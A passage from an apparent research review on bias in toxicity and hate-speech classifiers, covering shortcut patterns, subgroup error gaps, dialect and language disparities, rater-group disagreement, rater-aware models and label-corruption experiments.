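A word can be associated with toxicity in the data without affecting a particular classifier. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested the association and the effect separately. They gave a language model 5,000 training comments without their labels and asked it to propose surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any comment. From the 1,695 candidates, they removed duplicates and faulty programs, kept the patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a second part, and selected the ten best.

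They then trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect toxicity, and first checked whether each model called comments toxic more often when the comments contained the pattern but did not have the label associated with it. For the main test, they used GPT-4o to rewrite comments without the pattern while keeping the meaning. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. They then measured how far the predicted probability of toxicity fell. The table gives the results for one training run of BERT.

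| Pattern | Listed identities it contains | Change in probability (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" | None | −66.8 |
| Ethnic, religious or racial group names | Black, White, Christian, Muslim | −52.1 |
| Terms for racism or supremacy | Black, White | −49.5 |
| Sexual orientation terms | LGBTQ | −49.4 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | Black, White | −48.5 |
| Social issues such as sexism | None | −48.3 |
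| Race or ethnicity mentions | Black, White | −46.3 |
| Religious keywords | Christian, Muslim, other religions | −43.0 |
| Frequent "you" | None | −39.7 |
| Interjections | None | −24.3 |

Six of the ten patterns overlap with the benchmark's identity terms, although nobody had given the system that list. Four of the six contain "black" and "white", so they are not six independent findings. The patterns covered six of the benchmark's eight identities and missed only men and women, whose comments have the lowest toxic shares among the groups in Borkan and colleagues' table.

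The individual effects are upper bounds, because when a comment contained several of the patterns, the edit removed them together and the whole change counted toward each pattern's effect. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the rest, all of the ten patterns except interjections still had a significant effect on BERT.

The test shows that a classifier depends on a pattern, but not whether the dependence is a mistake. Insults had the largest effect, and they are part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava apply the same reasoning to film reviews and do not count words such as "terrible" as shortcuts.

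The word "you" is a clearer shortcut, and large language models use it too. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless Civil Comments posts that contained no "you" and 51% of those with at least four second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. People write "you" more often deep in a thread, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with each level of reply, while the raters' labels showed it falling slightly. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise. Error rates can therefore differ widely even between groups of comments that are not defined by identity.

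### Gaps that survive retraining

Surana fine-tuned a small language model on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments, and the model's overall AUROC was 0.94. The table shows its performance on comments about eight groups. The error gap is the group's error rate minus the background's, at a threshold of 0.5. The calibration gap is the group's average difference between predicted and actual toxicity, minus the background's.

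| Group mentioned | Test comments | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | Error gap (points) | Calibration gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 11.6 | 0.134 (0.096–0.205) |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 16.5 | 0.087 (0.075–0.166) |
| Black people | 146 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 16.7 | 0.085 (0.077–0.180) |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 9.3 | 0.061 (0.053–0.111) |
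| White people | 276 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 19.9 | 0.077 (0.064–0.144) |
| Christians | 474 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 3.8 | 0.032 (0.025–0.060) |
| Men | 506 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 5.1 | 0.033 (0.030–0.066) |
| Women | 566 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 3.6 | 0.029 (0.026–0.060) |

The five groups with the largest error gaps have only 83 to 276 test comments each. The intervals in the table are for the calibration gaps, but a rough calculation gives the error gaps a margin of about ±5 points for comments about White people and ±8 points for comments about Jewish people. The larger gaps are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their order is uncertain.

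The calibration gaps are harder to interpret because Surana sorts scores into 15 bands and adds up absolute differences, so chance errors do not cancel out. With 83 comments in 15 bands, even a perfectly calibrated model would appear miscalibrated. An interval that excludes zero is therefore weaker evidence than usual.

Differences in base rates also inflate the error gaps. A model that never flagged anything would be wrong on 8% of all comments and 28% of those about gay or lesbian people, a 20-point gap even though it ignores identity terms. The low BPSN values are better evidence that identity mentions raise scores. But the subgroup AUC is also low for comments about Black and White people, so the model has trouble telling toxic from harmless comments within these groups, and changing the threshold would not fix this.

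Surana tried two training methods designed to help the worst-served groups, GroupDRO and a simpler reweighting that gives rare groups more influence. Both raised the BPSN AUC for every group. For comments about White people, reweighting raised it from 0.78 to 0.88 but lowered the BNSP AUC from 0.95 to 0.83, and the error gap remained at about 20 points. Reweighting also made more of the errors confident, raising the share of harmless comments about White people that scored above 0.9 from 0.5% to 10.4%.

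Confident errors matter because moderators may review only the comments on which a model is least certain. Sending the ordinary model's least certain 30% of comments to moderators cut its error rate on the rest from 5.4% to 0.8%, but the gap for comments about White people was still 11 points. After GroupDRO training, sending uncertain comments to moderators did not reduce the error rate.

### When the sentences match

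Harmless comments about one group may be harder to classify than harmless comments about another, even for a model that ignores identity terms. For example, people who discuss racism may quote slurs. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed this difference by using identical sentences for every group. They took 421 templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors, and filled each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each template, they subtracted the average error for the other six groups from each group's error. They call a group's average difference its excess error.

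All four language models tested had a balanced accuracy above 0.95 on the full HateCheck suite. One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, a gap of at least 6.8 points. With matched sentences, its excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), roughly half the raw gap. Eight of the 13 false positives behind the 10.4% rate contained reclaimed slurs, which group members use among themselves. HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups, so the matched comparison excluded them.

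Gaps in how often the models missed hate speech were more persistent. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The models' stated reasons followed this pattern in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, although a stated reason may not be what determined the answer. When the models were given a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the two gaps fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither reduction was statistically significant.

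These results make a raw false positive gap weaker evidence that the identity term itself has an effect. The evidence about earlier classifiers stands, because Borkan and colleagues also used template sentences and still found large shifts in Perspective's scores. Errors on reclaimed slurs remain harmful despite the matched comparison, because people who use these words among themselves have their comments flagged, whatever the cause.

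Mentioning an identity group does not always raise the false positive rate, even for a classifier trained on Civil Comments. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) tested four classifiers on 1,954 English and Spanish speech recordings. When applied to transcripts, Detoxify, which was trained on Civil Comments and Wikipedia comments, had a lower false positive rate when the speaker mentioned a group, while a word-list classifier had a higher one.

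The other two classifiers were versions of the same network. The version given only the transcript made more false positives when a speaker mentioned a group, while the version also given the audio made fewer. Correcting the transcripts barely changed the text classifiers' rates. Tone of voice may help distinguish an attack from a neutral mention, but the audio version also had the lowest F1 score of the four.

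### Dialect

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes the two best-known studies of dialect bias, both from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets labelled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found a bias against African American English in all of them.

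Some of the bias was already in the labels. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters were less likely to call it offensive. If developers train and test a model on labels collected without that information, many of its false alarms count as correct answers. The measured gap then understates the problem by an amount that depends on who rated the comments.

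The dialect labels can also be wrong. In *twitteraae*, a large collection of tweets, they are probabilities from a statistical model, not the writers' own descriptions. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested a toxicity model for dialect bias using only tweets whose dialect the statistical model had assigned with more than 80% confidence, 10,000 for each of two dialects. This reduces mislabelling but favours the most distinctive examples, so the gap may be smaller for an average writer.

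*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) addressed the rating problem directly in a study of emotion classifiers. It collected 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area. In a labelled sample, only African American raters fluent in African American English judged the tweets with many features of that dialect. SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in General American English and 60% of those in African American English. The study measured anger rather than toxicity, and if different raters judged the two sets of tweets, they may have applied different standards. But those standards would have to differ greatly to explain a 35-point gap.

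### The language of the comment

Civil Comments is in English, so it cannot be used to test classifiers in other languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems in eleven languages using HateCheck and its multilingual version, for which native speakers wrote or checked the sentences. They measured how often each system flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, and how often it missed hateful sentences that contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows three of the systems: a classifier based on XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, newer models that check requests to chatbots for safety.

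| Language | Classifier: flagged / missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: flagged / missed | PolyGuard: flagged / missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% / 42% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| Spanish | 56% / 29% | 31% / 9% | 64% / 4% |
| French | 42% / 54% | 30% / 12% | 63% / 5% |
| Portuguese | 58% / 25% | 26% / 12% | 64% / 4% |
| Arabic | 44% / 52% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 58% / 19% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

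Qwen3Guard flags harmless sentences least often in Hindi, but it misses 77% of the hateful Hindi sentences. PolyGuard flags harmless sentences most often in Arabic and also misses more hate there than in any other language except Hindi.

The classifier's errors have a different cause. Its typical score for a harmless sentence is 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold flags more harmless sentences in Portuguese than in French. Separate thresholds would even out the errors but would not make the classifier accurate, because its AUROC for telling hateful sentences from harmless ones is between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language.

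More capable models widened the differences between languages. The average AUROC over nine languages was 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for the larger one, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. Individual native speakers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86 on the Arabic sentences, so these can be classified. Spelling may be part of the problem with Hindi. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that models which break words into common fragments handle unusual spellings and mixed scripts poorly.

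Chance alone produces a gap in error rate between the best and worst languages. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10% and 100 test sentences each, the expected gap would be 9.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues therefore compared each gap with the one they would expect if a system's true error rate were the same in every language. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap in false alarms was 11 points, which is what chance would produce. The gap in missed hate speech was 69 points, while chance would produce 24.

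The test sentences are also not translations of one another, so they may be harder in some languages than in others, and the two guard models were not built to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have ties to a company that develops systems for detecting online harm. They argue for the company's approach but did not test its products.

### Scores and distances

Most of these studies measure outputs (scores, flags and written answers), not how far apart two groups lie in a model's representation. Neither quantity determines the other. Suppose a representation has two numbers, which the last layer weights by 1.5 and 0. If mentioning a group raises the first number by 1, the weighted sum rises by 1.5 and the odds of toxicity are multiplied by about 4.5. If it raises the second number by 10, the comment moves ten times as far in the representation, but its score stays the same. A low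 BPSN AUC therefore does not measure latent separation. Unlike most of these studies, Alloula and colleagues measured latent separation directly, on Civil Comments.

In one experiment, Ravuru and Srivastava showed that error rates can change while the representation does not. They froze all of BERT except its last layer, which they retrained on comments balanced by toxicity and by the patterns they had found. Accuracy on the worst of 16 combinations of identity and label rose from 59% to 72%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Some of the gain may come from balancing toxic and harmless comments, which makes a classifier flag more comments of every kind. Erasing the patterns' directions from the representation raised the worst accuracy less, to 65%.

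*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses distances between examples to search for errors without a list of groups. The method links each example to its nearest neighbours and looks for a tightly linked set on which a classifier performs badly. The paper applies it to several kinds of data, including toxic comments. But the distances come from a separate pretrained model, so they do not show how the classifier itself arranges the comments.

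The evidence of separation is more direct for languages. *CREST* (2025), which presents a multilingual safety classifier, translated the same sentences into 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's representations for each language. Some languages formed clusters. Differences in topic cannot explain the distances between languages, because the sentences had the same content, but translation quality might.

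*Qwen-Scope* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract features from two Qwen3 models. For each of 13 languages, it picked the ten features that responded most selectively to toxic text, then compared the lists. Two languages that share five of their ten features have an overlap of 0.33, because five of the 15 distinct features are shared. Overlap was highest between related languages, especially European ones, and in the models' middle layers. Features found in English also detected toxicity in many other languages, more reliably in the larger model.

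*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trained hate-speech detectors on each of 14 languages and tested them on the others. The languages again formed clusters, and detectors transferred better within a cluster than outside it. Pooling the training data within a cluster improved detection, even for a language that was not used to define the cluster.

Multilingual models separate languages, and toxicity detectors make unequal errors across them. But the evidence for these two findings comes from different models and test sentences, so it is unclear whether a model makes more errors on languages that lie further from English in its representation. Arabic and Hindi would be useful test cases because both are among the 13 languages in *Qwen-Scope*, and the guard models missed hate in both at high rates.

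## Differences between groups of raters

A classifier can detect a comment's language and the identities it mentions from the text, but the text does not show who rated the comment. If researchers assign comments to raters at random, a model given only the text cannot predict which group of raters a label came from, so subgroup separability is 0.5.

This changes if different groups of raters label different kinds of text. Suppose a company sends all comments about gay people to gay raters and the rest to other raters. The topic then predicts the rater group, so a classifier can learn one standard for comments about gay people and another for everything else. The difference between raters becomes a difference between groups of comments, much as when errors affect only one group's labels.

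With random assignment, the rater groups differ only in the labels they give, and pooling the labels can hide that difference. Suppose 80% of the raters belong to group A and 20% to group B, and a comment seems toxic to 20% of group A and 80% of group B. The pooled share is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80%, or 32%, so at a threshold of 50% the label is "not toxic" and does not reflect the view of most of group B. Group B would have to supply half of the raters for the pooled share to reach 50%. Training on the share (0.32) preserves the disagreement but doesn't show that it is between groups, since a pool without group differences could also produce 32%.

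Latent separation, which compares examples with the same label, needs careful interpretation here. In this example, group B supplies only a fifth of the raters but half of the "toxic" ratings. Comments of this kind will therefore make up a larger share of the comments group B calls toxic than of those group A calls toxic, and the two sets may lie in different regions of a representation. Any distance between them would reflect the groups' judgements, even though the model cannot identify the raters.

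### Civil Comments with new raters

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) used three pools of US raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, for a total of 382,500 ratings. A third of the comments mentioned African American people, a third LGBTQ people, and a third neither. Because every pool rated every comment, a comment's text gave no information about which pool a rating came from.

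The table shows the control pool's odds of applying each label, divided by the other pool's odds.

| Label | Control / LGBTQ | Control / African American |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are small. A ratio of 0.957 means that if LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, control raters would call 9.6% toxic.

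Individual comments show larger differences than the averages do, and in both directions. One comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and all five LGBTQ raters but none of the control raters called it toxic. In another, the writer feared for gay relatives, and four control raters but no LGBTQ raters called it toxic. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average rating differed from each specialised pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale.

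Chance explains part of that 12%, because five raters is a small sample. If a population splits evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic" on a comment, two sets of five raters drawn from it will differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. Most comments in the sample were probably less divisive, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the large differences. Measuring its effect would have required a second control pool.

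Of the comments with large differences between rater groups, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those with no difference. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sample was designed so that two thirds of the comments mentioned one of the two identity groups.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a BERT classifier on each pool's ratings and compared the three classifiers with the Perspective API. The table shows their AUROC on three test sets.

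| Training data | Synthetic sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pool | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| LGBTQ pool | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| African American pool | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective (much more data) | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

The classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings was best on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments. It also had a higher BPSN AUC than the control classifier for "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim". The classifier trained on African American ratings did better on "Muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". None of the test sets used labels from the specialised pools, so a low score on Civil Comments may mean that the LGBTQ raters disagreed with the original raters, rather than that the classifier learned poorly.

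The BERT classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers have kept using the ratings. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) used them alongside the original labels. Newer datasets cover more kinds of rater. *GRASP* (2023) analyses one in which about 4,000 people from 21 countries rated posts from Jigsaw's toxicity datasets, which include Civil Comments. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested which rater attributes help explain polarised toxicity labels and, like Goyal and colleagues, found a role for ethnic background.

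### Raters inside and outside the targeted group

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 6,822 posts about eight groups. Of these, 2,520 are machine-written posts that stand alone, and the other 4,302 place such posts in short conversations written by a language model. Three members of the targeted group (the ingroup) and three other people (the outgroup) rated each post.

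The ingroup and outgroup disagreed on whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. The outgroup more often saw harm where the ingroup saw none, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, the outgroup more often missed harm that the ingroup saw.

The overall disagreement rate alone is not evidence of a group difference, because raters from the same population also disagree. Agreement between individual raters averaged a modest 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rough calculation from this figure suggests that two sets of three raters from the same population would disagree on about 27% of posts. The true rate of disagreement may be lower, because any group differences would have reduced the measured agreement. The ratings differed significantly between ingroup and outgroup, in opposite directions for different targets,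 which is better evidence of a group difference.

Suvarna and colleagues used the ingroup's labels as the truth for testing every model:

| Model | Accuracy against ingroup labels |
|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 64.3% |
| GPT-o4-mini | 69.7% |
| Llama trained on outgroup labels | 72.3% |
| Llama trained on both groups' labels | 74.9% |
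| Llama trained on ingroup labels | 75.2% |

Training on ingroup labels gave the best result, but the test set had only 669 posts. The lead was about 19 posts over training on outgroup labels and about two posts over training on both.

The two groups' labels matched on 72.5% of posts, which limits how well a model trained on the outgroup's labels can score. If it reproduced those labels perfectly, its accuracy in this table would be about 72.5%. Likewise, a model that matched every ingroup label would be only 72.5% accurate against the outgroup's labels.

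Raters in this study judged whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group. Outgroup raters therefore had to guess how other people would react, which is a reason to prefer the ingroup's labels. Goyal and colleagues instead asked whether a comment was likely to make people leave a discussion, and no single group has special authority on that.

### Models that take the rater as an input

A model can preserve disagreement by predicting each rater's label separately. One design gives every rater a separate output head. All raters share the representation z of a comment, but each rater r has separate weights, so the predicted chance that the rater calls the comment toxic is

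σ(w_r·z + b_r)

These heads need enough labels per rater. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) point out that crowdsourced datasets often have thousands of raters with about 20 labels each, which is too few to train a head well.

The other main design gives each rater an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns from that person's labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, writes such models as p(y | h, e), where h represents the text and e the rater. The model uses most of the same weights for every rater, so it needs fewer labels from each one.

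Suppose the embedding only adds a constant to the weighted sum before σ. To move the example comment from 20% for group A to 80% for group B, the constant must multiply the odds by 16. The same constant would raise a comment that 1% of group A call toxic to 14% for group B. The model would therefore predict that group B is stricter about every comment, when its members may object only to certain ones.

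Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, avoided this by letting the text determine how strongly the rater's embedding counts. Their model computes a weight from the sentence and the rater together, multiplies the rater's embedding by it, and adds the result to the input. The same comment therefore has a different representation for each rater, and a probe could in principle recover the rater's group from it. A probe could not do this in a model with separate heads, where all raters share one representation of the comment.

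Newer models adapt more of the network to the rater. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) uses a second network to generate a small set of weight changes for each rater from only the rater's ID. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) combines the text with rater and demographic embeddings and sends each combination to two or three of several specialised subnetworks.

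### Do rater embeddings follow demographic groups?

Zhang and Çöltekin report the clearest clustering by group. They trained a model to place raters who gave the same labels close together and raters who disagreed far apart. They then counted how many of each rater's 50 nearest neighbours shared an attribute with that rater. The table shows some of their results for hate speech. The last column was calculated from their figures for this report.

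| Attribute | Neighbours who share it | Expected by chance | Ratio | Share of the possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 63% | 24% | 2.6 | 51% |
| Political ideology | 42% | 16% | 2.6 | 30% |
| Age group | 47% | 23% | 2.0 | 30% |
| Gender | 83% | 50% | 1.6 | 65% |
| Race | 83% | 69% | 1.2 | 45% |

Zhang and Çöltekin rank the attributes by the ratio, which puts education first. But the ratio for race could not exceed 1.5, because 69% of neighbours would share a rater's race by chance. If we instead measure each attribute's increase over chance as a share of the largest possible increase, gender comes first and race moves ahead of ideology and age.

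A bigger problem is that the model computes each rater's vector from that rater's demographic profile. Two people with the same profile get the same vector even if they never agree, so some clustering is inevitable. Comparing the ratios with those from an untrained model, or from one trained on shuffled labels, would show how much of the clustering comes from the ratings.

The gain in prediction from rater information also depended on the text encoder. For hate speech, rater information raised the F1 score from 0.42 to 0.73 with Sentence-BERT, but only from 0.70 to 0.71 with BERT. For toxic comments, the gain was about 0.03 to 0.04 with BERT and with RoBERTa.

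Xu and colleagues also found that their subnetworks partly specialised by demographic group, although the training objective encouraged this. Their model had the lowest error in every demographic group on a set of 107,620 toxicity-rated comments. Only 40% of the raters appeared in both the training and test data, so the demographic information may have helped with unfamiliar raters.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Demographics*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 to predict ratings from 2,614 people across five tasks, including offensiveness and chatbot safety. Some versions of the model received each rater's age, gender, race and education, some received an ID number, and some received both. For raters in the training data, demographics slightly improved predictions on new texts, and the ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made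 no substantial difference. For raters absent from the training data, demographics hardly helped.

They argue that the model used the profile as a substitute for the ID. The gains were largest for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set, and people with common profiles saw no consistent gain. The experiment tests predictions rather than distances between embeddings, but it shows how an apparent group effect can come from recognising individuals. Its datasets were much smaller than the one on which Xu and colleagues got their best results, which may partly explain why the findings conflict.

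Embeddings learned without demographic profiles can mainly reflect other differences between raters. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) describes a test with invented raters, half of whom always agreed with the majority and half of whom always disagreed. The two halves separated clearly in the embeddings, and real raters also spread out according to how often they agreed with the majority.

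Deng and colleagues saw clusters with different demographic profiles only in a second kind of embedding. Here each label has a vector, and a rater's embedding is the average of the vectors for all the labels they have given. This average depends only on how often the rater uses each label, so two raters could have the same average while disagreeing on most texts. On a hate-speech dataset, the averages formed a spectrum that Deng and colleagues attribute to political attitudes. But with only two labels, every average must lie on the line between the two label vectors, whatever the raters believe.

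Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, help to reconcile the two sides. In three datasets, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. Group membership explains 26% in the example with groups A and B, so real differences are usually much smaller. With two equally large groups, 6.2% means that about 38% of raters in one group and 62% in the other call a comment toxic. That gap matters for a moderation policy, but knowing a person's group is little help in predicting their rating.

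Averaging over raters makes differences between groups easier to detect, because individual variation with variance σ² contributes only σ²/n to the squared error of an average over n raters. Wang and colleagues found that adding a rater's profile to a language model's prompt left its balanced accuracy for individual raters at about 0.59, but reduced the squared error of its average prediction for all raters of a text from 0.19 to 0.13. Some of this gain may come from the answers varying more. Without profiles, the model receives the same prompt for every rater, so its yes-or-no answers probably vary little and their average is often close to 0 or 1. Random variation in the answers could also bring their average closer to that of raters who disagree.

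Raters' opinions may be more useful than their demographics. In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) predicted raters' demographics from their survey answers and found the predicted demographics about as useful as the real ones. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how often they agree, trains one model per cluster and takes a majority vote across the models, so a cluster with an unusual view can still be outvoted, as group B was.

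### Error rates when groups disagree about the label

An error rate compares a model's answers with labels, so it depends on who provided the labels. Suppose two groups rate 1,000 comments. Most raters in each group call the same 100 comments toxic. Another 40 are called toxic by most of group A but not most of group B, and another 60 by most of group B but not most of group A. A classifier that always matches group A's majority makes no errors by A's labels. By B's labels, it misses 60 of 160 toxic comments (38%) and wrongly flags 40 of 840 non-toxic ones (5%).

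If group A dominates the rater pool, the published labels will mostly be A's, so a standard test will not detect these errors. Goyal and colleagues treat the specialised pool as correct and call such cases false negatives and false positives. More training data cannot remove all of these errors, because a classifier that gives one answer per comment must contradict one of the groups on each of the 100 disputed comments. Its error rates against the two groups' labels therefore add up to at least 10%.

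A model that predicts individual raters' labels avoids this conflict, but its accuracy is limited by the information it has about each rater. For the comment that 32% of the pool call toxic, predicting the same label for everyone is wrong for at least 32% of raters. Using each rater's group reduces this minimum to 20%, and reducing it further requires information about the individual.

Perspectivist models can still predict some raters less accurately than others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets without using demographic data. The algorithms made larger errors for raters who often disagreed with others, but not significantly larger errors for raters who had supplied fewer labels. If members of a group hold minority views more often, the group will have a higher error rate even though the model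 doesn't know who belongs to it.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that language models' judgements on three other datasets were furthest from those of male raters aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of female raters aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

Gaps of this kind depend partly on how many people from each group rate each item. Five raters usually give several different ratings, while a single rater gives only one, which a model either matches or misses. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) describes a check that kept one random rating per group and item. The gaps shrank substantially for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and a few reversed. They also shrank for instruction-tuned models, but the racial gap kept its direction in every one of them.

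## Experiments that corrupt one group's labels

Labels can be wrong more often for one group than for others, for instance because doctors overlook illness in that group or raters judge its members differently. In an ordinary dataset, the effects of these errors are hard to separate from those of group differences in age, base rate and image quality. To isolate the effects of label errors, researchers deliberately mislabel part of one group and compare the resulting model with one trained on the original labels.

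Jones and colleagues measured subgroup separability for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They also argue that when one group's labels contain errors, separability determines who is harmed.

### A prediction as a weighted average

Suppose a dataset contains groups A and B, and a model estimates the probability that an image x has the label "ill". The law of total probability splits this into two parts:

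p(ill | x) = p(ill | x, A) · p(A | x) + p(ill | x, B) · p(B | x)

The first factor in each product is the chance that such an image has the label "ill" if it comes from that group. The second is the chance that the image comes from that group, given only the image.

If the groups are easy to tell apart, one weight is close to 1 and the other close to 0, so the prediction for a patient from group B depends almost entirely on group B's labels. If the image contains no information about the group, the weights are the same for every image. Jones and colleagues made the two weights equal in this case, which is right only if the groups are the same size. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) instead weights each group by its share of the data.

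Suppose someone relabels a random 25% of group B's ill patients as healthy. A borderline image with a true illness probability of 0.6 then has a 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 probability of being labeled ill in group B. The table shows what an ideal model would predict if the groups were the same size.

| True probability | Separable groups: A | Separable groups: B | Inseparable groups: both |
|---|---|---|---|
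| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and a true probability of illness of 0.6, the model flags the image only in group A if the groups are separable, and in both groups if they are inseparable. With a true probability of 0.55, the model still flags the image only in group A if the groups are separable, but if they are inseparable, it misses the ill patients in both groups.

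In the separable case, the errors change decisions for group B's images with true probabilities between 0.50 and 0.67. In the inseparable case, they change decisions for both groups, but only between 0.50 and 0.57. Decisions on clear cases stay the same either way, since a true probability of 0.95 falls only to 0.71 in group B. But if more than half of group B's ill patients had the wrong label, a model that recognised the group would miss every ill patient in it.

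Most real groups lie between these extremes. If the model can be 80% sure of the group, the image with a true probability of 0.6 gets a prediction of 0.57 in group A and 0.48 in group B, so the model still misses only group B's patients. The harm also depends on group B's size. If the groups are inseparable and group B makes up only 10% of the data, the shared prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.585, which harms hardly anyone.

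When the groups are inseparable, false negative rates rise equally in both, so the error-rate gap does not change. A model can therefore satisfy equalised odds while missing more patients than it would if trained on correct labels. Testing against correct labels can reveal this loss, which a comparison between the groups would miss.

When the groups are separable, corrupting group B's labels makes the decision threshold wrong for that group but does not change the ranking within it. Multiplying all of group B's probabilities by 0.75 leaves its AUROC the same, and a separate threshold of 0.375 for group B would restore every original decision.

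The argument assumes that label errors are random and that the model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its training labels, but neither assumption fully holds in practice.

### Mislabelling a quarter of the ill patients

Jones and colleagues tested the argument on all eleven combinations. In each, they relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy. The mislabelled groups were women, patients aged 60 and over, non-White patients and people with darker skin (types IV to VI). For each combination, they trained ten networks on the corrupted labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all twenty on the original labels.

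Where separability was below 0.9, neither group's accuracy fell significantly. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost accuracy, and the loss grew with separability. The other group was mostly unharmed, as the argument predicts. Jones and colleagues suggest that the mislabelled groups in the less separable data recovered because the model applied what it had learned from the other group's correct labels.

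The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy also fell significantly for men, although their labels were intact. Jones and colleagues believe that the model learned separate rules for women and men, which left it fewer images to learn the men's rule from, but they did not test this. Sex was almost as separable in CheXpert, which has fewer images of men, yet they report no such loss there.

### Wrong labels lead models to encode the group

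The same experiment shows one way a disease model comes to encode group membership. Jones and colleagues probed the networks and found that encoding rose significantly with separability only among those trained on corrupted labels.

The corrupted labels make it useful for the network to encode the group. If 25% of ill women are labelled "healthy", an image of a woman with clear signs of disease is less likely to be labelled "ill" than a similar image of a man. A network that encodes the patient's sex can therefore predict the training labels better. With the original labels, sex may add little to what the signs of disease already show.

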